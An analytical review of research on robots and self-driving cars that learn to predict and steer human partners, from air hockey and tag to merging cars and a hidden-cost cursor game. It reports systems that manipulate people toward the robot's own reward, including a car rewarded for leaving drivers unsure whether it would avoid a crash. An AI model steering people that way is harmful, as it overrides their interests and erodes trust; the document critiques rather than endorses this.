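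Tian and colleagues tested a mild form of misleading teaching on ten people, who used hand gestures to steer a robot arm that pulled to one side. When the robot was teaching, it exaggerated the pull at first, and people's commands were then closer to ideal than when they learned unaided (p = 0.001). The participants didn't feel that they had improved more or understood the robot better with teaching, so people may not notice that a robot is teaching them and may have no chance to object.

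The payoff table also leaves out how a failure affects trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that failed on purpose three times. Their average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. When the robot missed its grip or put a piece in the wrong place, people trusted it more if it admitted that something had gone wrong. A vague admission worked about as well as naming and correcting the fault. These failures were harmless, and the researchers told participants beforehand to expect minor errors and explained the study afterwards. A robot in someone's kitchen would have to be designed to give similar warnings and explanations.

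People may give the robot less to do after repeated failures. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that people became less willing to give a robot further tasks after as few as two errors. In the clearing game, a second failure has a 10% chance if α is 0.9 and a 27% chance if α is 0.73. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work in which robots that planned around people's trust manipulated them in ways that harmed the longer relationship.

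A designer should therefore probably try other ways of teaching first. When HERB told people about its camera, most of them changed what they did. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) suggests that a robot could give subtle warnings or ask for confirmation at critical steps when someone trusts it too much. A robot that can't speak can use movement. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed motions that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't, and people who saw them were more willing to work with the robot again. The table-clearing robot could strain towards the far bottle without ruining the round.

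If only a real failure will convince people, the robot should choose one that has minor consequences and shows a true limit, and someone should tell them it was deliberate. Pagliarani and colleagues propose planned first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. In such a session, the robot could fail at the far bottle as often as necessary. The blue bin would be empty, and the user would know they were watching a demonstration.

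## Air hockey and merging cars: predicting how a partner's strategy will change

In the table-carrying and table-clearing models, the designer decides beforehand how people change. People either switch to the robot's plan with probability α or learn the payoff table one row at a time. Such a rule would be hard to write for an air hockey opponent who keeps changing where they aim. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) instead has the robot learn the rule from experience.

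The method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), divides time into encounters, such as one shot at the goal or one attempt to overtake a car. Within an encounter, the partner (who may be an opponent) follows one latent strategy, z, which the robot can't see. Between encounters, the partner may change z in response to what the robot just did. In air hockey, z might be "aim left", and a block on the left might lead the opponent to aim right next time.

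### Learning a strategy that nobody has labelled

The robot keeps a record of each encounter, listing the states it was in, the actions it took and the rewards it received. It learns from these records in four steps:

1. The encoder, a neural network, takes the record of one encounter and turns it into a short list of numbers, which is its prediction of z for the next encounter.
2. In the next encounter, the robot follows a policy that depends on the predicted z as well as on the current state. The same puck position can therefore lead to different actions, depending on where the robot expects the shot to go.
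3. A second network, the decoder, takes the predicted z and the robot's own states and actions in that encounter, and tries to reconstruct the rewards and the next states.
4. The training program uses the decoder's errors to adjust both networks.

Nobody tells the robot where the opponent was aiming. Without information about the aim, the decoder can't predict which blocks will earn a reward, so the encoder can reduce the prediction errors only by putting that information into z. The robot doesn't need to watch the opponent's movements, because its own successes and failures reveal enough about the aim.

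### Why look beyond the current encounter

The policy learns by trial and error to maximise

Σᵢ γⁱ · E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ]

The inner sum adds up the rewards within encounter i. The outer sum adds these totals across encounters, with γ, a number between 0 and 1, giving later ones less weight. With only the inner sum, the robot would maximize its reward against the partner's current strategy, but the outer sum also gives it a reason to change the partner's next strategy.

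In one simulated task, a robot chases a hidden target on a circle. After each encounter, the target moves one step around the circle, in a direction that depends on whether the robot stopped inside or outside it. The robot always starts nearer the top.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target has four possible places. The robot's penalty for reaching it is 1 at the top, 2 on either side and 3 at the bottom. If the robot stops just inside the circle, the target moves one step clockwise. If the robot overshoots, it receives an extra penalty of 0.2 and the target moves one step anticlockwise.

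A robot that considers only the current encounter never overshoots. The target then goes from top to right to bottom to left, and the average cost is 2. A robot that considers later encounters overshoots whenever the target is on the right. This adds 0.2 to the current cost, but it sends the target back to the top, where the cost is 1, instead of on to the bottom, where it is 3. The cost then alternates between 1 and 2.2, for an average of 1.6. Overshooting is worthwhile for any γ above about 0.1.

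The objective does not explicitly reward influence, and the robot steers the target only because some strategies are easier for it to deal with. The Stanford AI Lab describes the same pattern in the real simulations. A robot trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method, had no model of the target and went to the centre of the circle every time. A robot using LILI without the outer sum found the target wherever it was, and one using the full version trapped the target near the top.

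### Blocking shots from a robot and from a person

In the air hockey experiment, a robot arm defended a goal against a second robot that followed a script. The second robot could shoot left, down the middle or right, and always aimed away from where the defender had last blocked. The Stanford AI Lab reports that SAC blocked only on its left side, while LILI learned to predict where the next shot would go and blocked in different directions.

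The defender also earned a bonus for blocking on the left. Without the outer sum, the opponent used its three shots about equally often. With it, 41% of the shots went left, because the defender had learned to make the opponent alternate between left and middle. (Perfect alternation would have given 50%.)

There is much less evidence from people. The Stanford AI Lab reports that LILI blocked 73% of a human player's shots, but the player was following the same pattern as the scripted robot. The test therefore showed that LILI could cope with a person's imperfect aim, but not whether it could cope with strategies that people choose for themselves. It also used the version of LILI that doesn't try to influence anyone. The researchers had planned to test the full version on people, but found it too brittle.

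The driving experiments were entirely in simulation. A robot car repeatedly overtakes a slower car, which pulls into whichever lane the robot last used to pass. A robot that repeats what worked last time will therefore hit the slower car, while one that has learned this rule can choose another lane.

### Rewarding the robot for a partner who stays the same

A robot that faces many strategies has to learn a good response to each, and also how the partner moves between them. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, proposed that the robot should instead get the partner to settle on one strategy. Their method, SILI, changes the reward to

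R = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable

In most of their experiments, R_stable is 0 if the predicted strategy is the same as in the previous encounter and −1 if it has changed. The weight β sets how much stability matters. In the simplest pursuit game, the robot did best with β between 0.4 and 0.8. With a lower value it didn't learn to stabilise the target, and with a much higher one it neglected the chase.

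In the version of the driving task used to test SILI, the robot can stop the two cars from competing for a lane by moving left early. The other driver then has time to react, and keeps right in the next encounter. If the robot moves late, the driver tries to cut it off. Among the methods without direct knowledge of the driver's plans, only SILI learned to avoid every collision.

In another task, a speaker uses a code that may change to tell the robot which of three places to go to. If the robot makes a detour past the speaker, the code stays the same. SILI learned to make the detour after about 250 encounters, and eventually did better than a robot that was told the current code every time. That robot still had to learn what the messages meant in each code, whereas SILI had only one code to learn. LILI discovered the detour after about 1,250 encounters, but gave it up because its reward fell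 at first.

Stability can help both sides. Wang and colleagues give the example of a volleyball player who steps back so that her teammate knows to take the ball. But the formula includes only the robot's reward. They say that stabilising shouldn't hurt task performance in the long run if the partner can settle on a strategy that is at least as good for the robot's reward as any other. In most of their tasks, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot's reward.

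Suppose the woman in the kitchen is still trying both dishwasher programmes to find out which she prefers, and the arm's work is equally easy with either. Her experiments don't affect R_task, but with β at 0.5, each change of programme lowers the arm's reward by half a point. The arm would earn the most reward by discouraging her from trying eco again. She could then be stuck with the worse programme, as in the assistive bandit, except that here the robot's reward would favour keeping her there. A designer could avoid this by including her satisfaction in the task reward, but the robot would then need information about what she wants.

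### When the way of changing also changes

LILI and SILI assume that the partner always reacts to the robot by the same rule, which Sagheb and colleagues identify as a general weakness of latent-strategy methods. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) lets the rule vary. Its robot predicts the next strategy from the last four encounters instead of the last one, because a longer history can show which rule the partner is using. If the robot blocks on the left and the opponent next shoots to the right, the opponent may be avoiding the robot or just cycling through the directions in a fixed order, and a few more shots will usually show which.

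With a new partner, the robot keeps the policy it has already learned and retrains only the encoder and decoder. Someone who builds towers in an unfamiliar order still needs the robot to push blocks across a table, so the robot doesn't have to learn to push again. After retraining, it predicts the reward that each of 10 to 80 stored courses of action would earn with this partner, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward.

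They tested this with 18 people. The robot pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the person stacked them without being told the robot's target tower. If someone builds from the bottom up, for example, the robot can influence the tower by pushing the intended bottom block closest. Within 35 towers, RILI learned to space out the blocks so that people built the target tower. SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, and people then stacked them roughly at random.

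But the researchers told people which rule to follow, so the study tested how well a robot finds an assigned rule. Six people built from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in, and RILI hadn't practised with the last of these rules. With two methods and three rules, there were only about three people in each combination. The difference was highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test seems to have counted each person's last five towers as separate results, 90 in all, so it probably overstates the certainty.

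### A game of tag with 22 people

In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) developed the method further and let people choose more freely. This version of RILI has separate encoders for the partner's current strategy (z) and the rule by which that strategy changes (p). It also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, so that it can choose a safer action when the uncertainty is high.

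In one study, 22 people played tag on a computer by choosing a place to hide on a circle. The robot had no practice beforehand and didn't restart its learning when a new person started playing. Over 15,000 rounds with each method, RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. People devised their own ways of escaping, but the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle because people in early trials had always jumped to the point opposite the robot.

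This study also offers some evidence that the robot influenced real people. The robot started in the upper half of the circle, so it could catch people there more easily. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there more often with RILI than with LILI (p < 0.001). However, if everyone played an equal number of rounds, each person played about 680 with each method, so the last 1,000 came from only two people. These players may have preferred that half when they faced the movements RILI happened to make.

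In a second study, 11 people chose from five coloured blocks while a robot arm tried to choose the same colour without seeing their choice. RILI had practised with simulated people who copied the robot, avoided its last choice or went through the blocks in order. Over 30 rounds with each method, RILI matched 10 of the 11 people more often than LILI did. LILI chose the middle block 87% of the time. This is sensible for a robot that can't predict the person's choice, because the middle block is never far from the right one.

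The exception was a person who used a familiar pattern with LILI. With RILI, this person started at the ends and moved inwards, a pattern RILI had never practised with. The researchers had asked everyone to keep to one pattern and not to choose at random, so the robot adapted to people who were trying not to change how they played.

RILI also models rule changes narrowly. In its simulations, the partner switches rules at random, usually with a 1% chance after each encounter, regardless of what the robot has done. This doesn't cover a driver who becomes more aggressive because the robot car keeps cutting in. When the simulated partner switched after 20% of encounters, RILI did worse, though still better than the alternatives.

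### Re-estimating the person after each round

A simpler approach is to update a description of the person after each round and assume that it will hold for the next one. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) does this for people who repeat a job with a robot arm. Its system, RAPIDDS, records where a person moves and how long each task takes. It starts from earlier workers' data, adjusts its estimates to the individual, and then plans the order of the tasks and the arm's movements. In early rounds, it varies who does what so that it can observe the person doing more tasks.

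In the experiment, 32 people prepared and painted a workpiece while a robot arm mixed paint from two trays. Each person fixed the piece in a vice with either the left or the right hand, and the arm could get in the way if it was using the tray on that side. The arm had to choose its first tray before it could see which hand the person would use, so reacting to the person's choice would have been too late. Once it had learned which hand the person used, it could finish with the tray on that side earlier.

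Each participant did seven rounds with each of four versions of the robot, which adapted to their movements, their timing, both or neither. Penalties for working too close together were lower when the robot adapted to movements (p < 0.001), and penalties for delay were lower when it adapted to timing (p < 0.005). People also preferred the versions that adapted to their movements, and reported that the robot got in their way less.

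Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes people behave consistently, although tiredness or the robot's actions might change their behaviour. This assumption was easier to meet in the experiment because the researchers assigned each person a hand and a brushing speed and trained them until they were consistent.

Re-estimation works well for a left-handed worker, whose handedness doesn't depend on what the robot did last. But the air hockey opponent aims somewhere else after every successful block, so a defender that uses re-estimation and expects each shot to repeat the last one will be wrong each time. LILI can learn that pattern, but the painting robot needed only seven rounds, partly because its designers had already specified what it should measure.

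### How many encounters it takes

LILI and RILI have to discover for themselves what matters about a partner, and that takes a lot of data. If each encounter were one evening with the dishwasher, the experiments would have lasted this long:

| Experiment | Encounters | At one a day |
|---|---|---|
| Painting with RAPIDDS | 7 | 1 week |
| Matching blocks with RILI, after practice | 30 | 1 month |
| RILI's practice with simulated people for that task | 10,000 | 27 years |
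| Learning tag from nothing | 15,000 | 41 years |
| Simulated pursuit with about 300 partners | 30,000 | 82 years |

Harder tasks take longer still. When a simulated partner chose three of eight objects in order, RILI hadn't reached the best possible performance after 50,000 encounters.

Practising with simulated people makes the method usable, but the designer's assumptions about how people change, which LILI was meant to replace, now determine which simulated people the robot practises with. If real people react in ways the designer didn't expect, the robot has to learn the difference slowly. Parekh and Losey asked people online how they would escape in the pursuit game and turned the answers into four new rules. All the methods did worse at first, and RILI recovered over the next 1,000 encounters, which would take nearly three years if a person and a robot washed dishes together once a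 day.

Parekh and Losey also adapted a theorem about how well a robot will do with new partners, if they come from the same population as its practice partners and the robot has stopped learning. With costs on a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost with new partners is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

average cost with practice partners + √( (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N )

N is the number of practice partners, and KL, which is never negative, measures how far training has moved the robot's predictions from their starting point. For a 95% guarantee, the margin is at least 0.26 with 40 practice partners, about a quarter of the scale. With about 1,000 partners, the smallest possible margin falls to 0.06. The robot may well do better than the guarantee, as it did in the simulations, but a factory that wanted a useful guarantee would need far more partners than any of these user studies had.

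### What z stands for

When HERB estimates α at 0.25, an engineer can read the number and decide whether it seems right. In RILI, z is a list of ten numbers with no assigned meanings. Parekh and Losey suggest what it could represent in each task, such as a hiding place or a chosen block, but z is trained only to help the decoder predict the robot's rewards. If people move more slowly when they are tired and are therefore easier to catch, z may come to encode tiredness, and an engineer could not easily tell that from the ten numbers.

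For the same reason, these methods can't tell a new objective from a new strategy. Suppose a worker used to choose the same colour of block as the robot and now avoids that colour. She may have started to enjoy beating the robot, which is a new objective. Or she may still want to finish both towers but be leaving the green blocks for the robot because they are running out, which is a new strategy. Her choices and the robot's rewards are the same either way, so RILI would learn the same z and p.

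The robot can predict her next block equally well in both cases, which may be enough for matching colours. But when someone refills the tray of green blocks, only the helpful worker will go back to matching the robot. RILI could learn to predict this too if it had seen enough trays refilled, but it still wouldn't infer that one of the workers had been trying to help.

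## Driving beside the same robot car 36 times: how influence fades

LILI and RILI learn from experience how a partner will react, while an older method calculates the reaction from the partner's own interests. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) developed that method for self-driving cars in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Until then, self-driving cars had mostly predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. A car like that can wait a long time to change lanes, because it doesn't predict that other drivers will tend to slow down when it starts to move over.

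The newer car predicts how a driver would respond to each possible plan and chooses the one that earns it the most reward. In a driving simulator, this produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. In each case, the behaviour of the 10 participants shifted in the intended direction.

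### The car as leader, the driver as follower

The method treats each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and makes a best response. The car plans as the leader:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(s, u_R, u_H*(s, u_R))

u_H*(s, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(s, u_R, u_H)

Here, s is the current situation, u_R is the car's sequence of steering and acceleration commands over the next few moments, and u_H is the driver's. R_R and R_H are their total rewards. The second line is part of the first, so the car has to solve the driver's problem as well as its own for every plan it considers. This is called nested optimisation. The car's model of R_H comes from people's driving in a simulator (Sadigh, 2020, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*).

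*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) assumes a leader and a follower, although real drivers don't take turns, because otherwise the car would have to predict a driver who is predicting the car, and so on without end. Even with this assumption, the calculation is so slow that each car considers its influence on only one driver. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) still presents the nested formula as a way to plan around people's reactions.

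An example with invented speeds shows what leading is worth. A driver moves at speed 3 if they keep going and 1 if they brake. The driver's reward is their speed, minus 100 for a collision. The car is meant to slow the driver down, so its reward is the negative of the driver's speed, minus 10 for a collision.

| | Driver keeps going | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | Collision: car −13, driver −97 | Car −1, driver 1 |
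| Car stays in its lane | Car −3, driver 3 | Car −1, driver 1 |

If the car leads, it merges, because the driver's best response is to brake. But if the driver commits first to keeping going, the car's best response is to stay in its lane, and the driver gets 3 instead of 1. If both act as leader, they crash.

### What drivers did by the last encounter

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested how people respond when they meet such a car repeatedly. The rewards had the same form as in the example, plus a penalty of 10 for a driver who left the road. Each participant met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car planned every encounter as a separate game.

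Of the 63 people recruited online, 45 passed a test on the instructions. They watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another 10 people drove in person, with a steering wheel and pedals. Both groups saw a score that rewarded progress and penalised collisions.

The car slowed people down at first, but by the last encounter the online participants passed it more often and the drivers in person got further along the road:

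| Setting | Online: more passing | In person: more progress |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = 4.58, p < 0.001 | t(9) = 2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = 3.84, p < 0.001 | t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | Z = 1.16, p = 0.248 | t(9) = 5.6, p < 0.001 |
| All three | Z = 5.80, p < 0.001 | t(29) = 5.95, p < 0.001 |

The online participants rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way, so the car had little influence to lose. The exception doesn't extend to the people behind the wheel, whose clearest change was at the roundabout. Their average gain there was about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the individual gains, compared with 0.8 on the highway and 1.0 at the intersection. (These figures follow from the t values, and with 10 people they are imprecise.)

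The researchers had the drivers practise without the robot car until they reached expert-level scores, so that later changes in their driving would be less likely to come from getting better at using the simulator. Steering skill can't explain the change in the online participants, who only chose from a menu. But practising without another car doesn't teach anyone how to drive near one, and the study had no comparison group that met a car that wasn't designed to slow them down. Some of the change may therefore be what people would learn around any car.

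### A response rule that can change too

The Stackelberg car expects the same reaction to the same merge every time. In their 2025 framework, Sagheb and colleagues replaced that assumption with a driver who changes at two speeds:

a_H = π(s, z)

z′ = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

The first line gives the driver's action, a_H, which depends on the situation and the driver's current strategy, z, such as driving cautiously. The second gives the short-term dynamics. After the car's action, a_R, the driver switches to a new strategy, z′, according to a response rule, φ, such as "be cautious when the car merges". The third line gives the long-term dynamics, in which the car's behaviour gradually changes the rule. After enough merges, φ may become "speed up when the car starts to move over".

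In the BAIT controller, φ was the driver's belief about the car. Here it can be a belief, a set of rules or the weights of a neural network, as long as it governs how z changes.

The car observes s and the driver's last action but has to infer z and φ, so its problem is a MOMDP, like HERB's with the table. It tries to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward over the whole series of encounters. It may therefore pass up a merge now to keep the driver's response rule from changing, or act mainly to find out what that rule is.

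Both older approaches are special cases. Stackelberg planning results from dropping φ and letting z be the car's own plan, which the driver is assumed to see. Nothing important is then hidden from the car, and the driver's best response to the plan gives the nested formula again. Latent-strategy methods such as LILI result from holding φ constant and having the car act as if it will know every hidden value at the next step. The car then plans from its best current guess and has no reason to test the driver.

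The computation the framework needs grows quickly with the number of drivers. If z and φ each have five possible values, one driver gives 25 combinations and three drivers give 15,625. Sagheb and colleagues tested the framework with one robot and one person at a time, and they leave open which simplifications would work for several people.

### Merging less often to keep the option

Their first simulation shows why the long-term part matters. The simulated driver began as a follower but became a leader if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver went back to following.

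Suppose this driver is in the example above and starts counting again after each crash. A Stackelberg car merges every time to influence the driver. It earns −1 in each of the first four encounters and −13 in the fifth, when the driver refuses to brake and they collide, so it averages −3.4. That is worse than a car that never merges, which averages −3. A car programmed to account for the driver's rule can merge in every second encounter without provoking the driver, and average −2.

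Over 100 encounters in the actual simulation, the car using the full framework slowed the driver more than the Stackelberg car did, had fewer collisions and earned more reward (p < 0.001 for each). These differences were large (1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations). But the designers had given the car only two possible values of φ, "leads" and "follows", and this driver's φ was always one of them. The car would presumably have done worse with a driver who changed in a way that neither value described.

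They also compared the framework with a latent-strategy method in three tasks: chasing someone round a circle, overtaking, and reaching for the same object as a partner. Each robot met 50 simulated people 100 times. The full framework influenced the simulated people more often in every task (p < 0.001), by 0.9 standard deviations in the chase, 1.5 in overtaking and 0.6 in reaching. When a simulated person changed their response rule, the latent-strategy robot had to relearn their pattern.

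### Staying hard to predict

Before they had this framework, the same group tried a simpler remedy. If people escape the car's influence by learning to anticipate it, then making it harder to anticipate might preserve the influence. Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in their 2022 paper. They added random noise to the car's movements, rewarded it for varying its route, or rewarded it for keeping people unsure of its goals. The third used the objective

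R = Σ r_R + λ · H(b)

Here b is the driver's belief about whether the car is trying to avoid a collision, and λ sets how much the car is rewarded for the driver's uncertainty. H is entropy, which measures that uncertainty. It is 1 bit when the driver thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and 0.08 bits when the driver is 99% sure of one.

In the merging example, a little doubt is enough. If the driver keeps going and thinks the car will stay out of the way with probability q, they expect

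3q − 97(1 − q)

For this to be better than the 1 they get from braking, q must be above 0.98. A driver who sees a 3% chance that the car won't avoid them should therefore brake. Such a small doubt is enough because a crash would be so much worse for the driver than a delay. So the method keeps its influence over people by leaving them unsure whether the car would try to avoid hitting them.

The researchers tried the car on five kinds of simulated driver, two of which imitated the early and late behaviour of the people in the 36-encounter study. Rewarding the car for keeping drivers uncertain about its goals slowed every kind of driver more than plain Stackelberg planning or added noise did.

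They then tested it on 11 people with a real drone. The participants walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while the drone flew across their path. Each person met each of the two versions 25 times. The Stackelberg drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The other switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when the person was very close. The switching drone spent less time in reverse (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

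This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. A drone that sometimes waits longer before backing off may spend less time in reverse even if people walk exactly as before, so the measure partly reflects the drone's own rule. The test also treats crossings by the same person as independent, and it uses 328 pairs, although 11 people making 25 crossings each would give only 275.

The experiment also did not establish that influence fades with the predictable drone. That drone backed away for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant. The published p-value of 0.09 is one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.18.

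The 2025 paper describes this drone experiment again, as a one-step approximation of the framework in which φ is the person's estimate of the drone's goal. This second description shouldn't count as a separate result.

### Twenty drivers, 180 encounters each

In the 2025 paper's new experiment, 20 people drove on a highway and through an intersection. Each person encountered three versions of the car 30 times in each setting: the Stackelberg car, a Stackelberg car with random noise, and a car using an approximate solution of the full framework.

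In both settings, people made less progress against the third car than against either of the others (p < 0.001). Which car people faced explained roughly 14% of the variation in progress on the highway but only 4% at the intersection. (These shares, like the standard deviations above, are calculated from the published test statistics.) The third car also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

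The tests treat 600 encounters by 20 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also compare averages over all the encounters, so they show that the third car had more influence overall, but not that its influence faded more slowly. Sagheb and colleagues rely on plots and examples to show the slower fading, such as a car that still crossed the intersection first after 30 encounters.

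People found the third car hardest to predict and said they changed their driving more because of it. Its reward contained no bonus for being unpredictable, so its behaviour must have come from planning around how the driver would adapt. Random noise should also make a car harder to predict, but it didn't have the same effect. Drivers can probably learn to ignore random movements, but not a car that adjusts its plan in response to theirs.

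This influence had a cost for the people on the receiving end. Mun and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later argued that unpredictability narrows safety margins and erodes trust. Their BAIT controller has a penalty with two parts:

β · (cost of losing influence) + (1 − β) · (cost of losing trust)

The designer can set β anywhere from 0, where only trust counts, to 1, where only influence counts. In the simulator, drivers trusted the car that balanced the two only slightly more than the deliberately unpredictable car, and less than the predictable one.

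### Who gains when influence lasts

In the 36 encounters, the robot car was rewarded only for slowing the person down and avoiding collisions, while participants earned points for getting ahead. Adding the two rewards cancels the speed terms and leaves only the penalties for crashing and going off the road. A car that weighted both rewards equally would therefore have had no reason to slow anyone down.

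The car's fading influence meant that the participants had learned to do what the experimenters asked. If the car had kept its influence, they would have kept losing points to it. The method "fails" in the long term when measured by the car's reward, but the drivers were working towards that outcome.

The 2025 paper also defines influence from the robot's point of view. A robot's behaviour is influential if it makes the person act differently from before and raises the robot's own expected reward, whether the person gains or loses. By this definition, HERB influences someone when it gets them to turn the table clockwise, and so does a car that holds up a stranger for no good reason. The definition excludes a robot that makes people more aggressive but gains nothing from it, although Sagheb and colleagues warn about this kind of side effect.

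They still make a serious case for studying influence. A robot that shares a road with people will affect how they drive, whether or not its designer has thought about it. Drivers may learn to be aggressive toward a car that keeps merging aggressively, or to cut in front of one that always yields. A designer who models these effects can at least anticipate them.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) provides some evidence of the second problem outside simulators. In its field experiment, people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other car was autonomous. The experimenters attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. A self-driving car that has to merge before its exit must be able to get drivers to make room, and most of those drivers lose only a second or two. Sadigh similarly argues that cars that account for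 their influence can be more assertive and efficient, and in many settings safer.

The objection is that the framework lets a robot keep its influence without giving it any reason to use that influence well. Sagheb and colleagues write of "regulating" influence, but in the equations this means controlling people's behaviour more reliably to raise the robot's reward, with no limit on how far the robot may go. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that intentional manipulation begins in the design phase, when a goal such as compliance becomes part of the system's objective and so takes priority over the user's interests. It also finds the risk greatest in long-term interactions, where influence can build up.

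That argument is about a robot's users, and a driver in the next lane isn't one. Other people on the road may be glad if a car slows down someone who is speeding. The 2022 paper gives this as a reason for the car's goal, with the example of a robot that keeps drivers below the speed limit. But the reward in the experiments doesn't include a speed limit. If the limit were 60, the car would gain as much from slowing a law-abiding driver from 50 to 40 as from slowing a speeding driver from 70 to 60. It would gain more by making either of them stop.

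A designer could correct this by penalising only the speed above the limit:

−max(0, speed − 60)

The car would then have no reason to hold up anyone driving at 50, no matter how well it could predict their response, but a driver who wanted to do 70 would still have reason to get past it.

People may have less reason to resist if the car slows them for their own benefit, for example because it has detected an accident beyond the next bend. Researchers could test this by repeating the 36 encounters with a hidden hazard on the road, so that drivers who yield score more than drivers who pass. If people still learned to ignore the car, its loss of influence would be a problem for them too.

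## A game of hidden costs: a machine that steers people without knowing their goals

The drivers could see the robot car and learn its habits, and the car planned with a model of what drivers want. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied people who couldn't see the machine they were playing against. The machine had no model of their goals, but one version still led them most of the way to the outcome it scored highest. (A journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The figures here come from the preprint.)

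Participants recruited online moved a cursor left or right to keep a black bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. It depended on the cursor's position, h, which ran from −1 to 1, and on a number, m, which the machine chose and the participants never saw. The machine saw h and had a cost of its own:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

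machine's cost = ½m² − hm + h²

The researchers picked these formulas so that the two sides' goals were neither the same nor opposite. The person's cost is lowest, at zero, when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7. The machine's cost is lowest, also at zero, when both are 0. But each side controls only one of the two numbers.

### Where the game can end

Suppose each side takes the other's action as given and makes its best response. For any m, the person's cost is lowest when h = m/3 − 2/15. For any h, the machine's cost is lowest when m = h, so it copies the cursor. Both equations hold only when h = m = −0.2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither side can gain by changing only its own action. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, found that pairs of people mostly ended up at such points in games of movement and effort.

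A person who knows that the machine copies can do better. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, the reverse of the driving experiments, where the car led.

The formulas give these costs for the outcomes that matter in the experiments:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
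|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's responses | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### A machine that copies slowly or quickly

In one experiment, the machine moved towards the cursor 60 times a second:

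new m = m + s · (h − m)

The speed, s, took seven values between 0 and 1. At 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, and at 1 it copied the cursor immediately. Each of 20 people played two 40-second trials at each speed. The program sometimes swapped left and right between trials so people couldn't just memorise a good position.

People settled near −0.2, the Nash equilibrium, with the slowest machine, and near 0.2, as if they were leading, with the fastest. Neither result differed significantly from its predicted value (p = 0.20 and p = 0.49), and each was far from the other equilibrium.

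The machine's speed matters because when it is slow, the person doesn't see the later consequences of a move right away. At s = 0.003, the machine takes about four seconds to close half the distance to the cursor. Suppose both sides are at 0.2. If the person moves left to −0.07, their cost drops at once from 0.080 to 0.044. But then the machine follows, and if the person keeps making the best immediate move, both drift to −0.2, where the person's cost is 0.144. With a fast machine, the bar grows as soon as the cursor leaves 0.2.

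One participant commented that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still". Keeping the cursor still is a good strategy when the machine is slow, because someone who waits at 0.2 until the machine arrives keeps their cost at 0.080.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), Isa, Wu and colleagues at the same university found the same shift when the person, the machine or both had two numbers to control. They tested each version on 30 people. Another 30 saw a small map of the costs around their cursor, and this moved them back towards the Nash equilibrium. The map showed what each position would cost if the machine stayed where it was, so it probably encouraged people to make the best immediate move.

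With the ordinary display, the machine in that study did best at a medium speed, because its optimum lay halfway between the slow and fast outcomes and people playing against a medium-speed machine ended up close to that optimum. In a game like this, a designer could steer people just by setting the machine's speed.

### A machine that models the person's responses

In another experiment, with 20 new people, the machine followed a rule, m = L · h, and held it fixed during each 20-second trial. The slope L started at 1, so the machine at first copied the person. In every second trial, the machine added a small constant to m and measured how far people moved in response. It then calculated the best slope to use with someone who responds that way, and repeated the process ten times.

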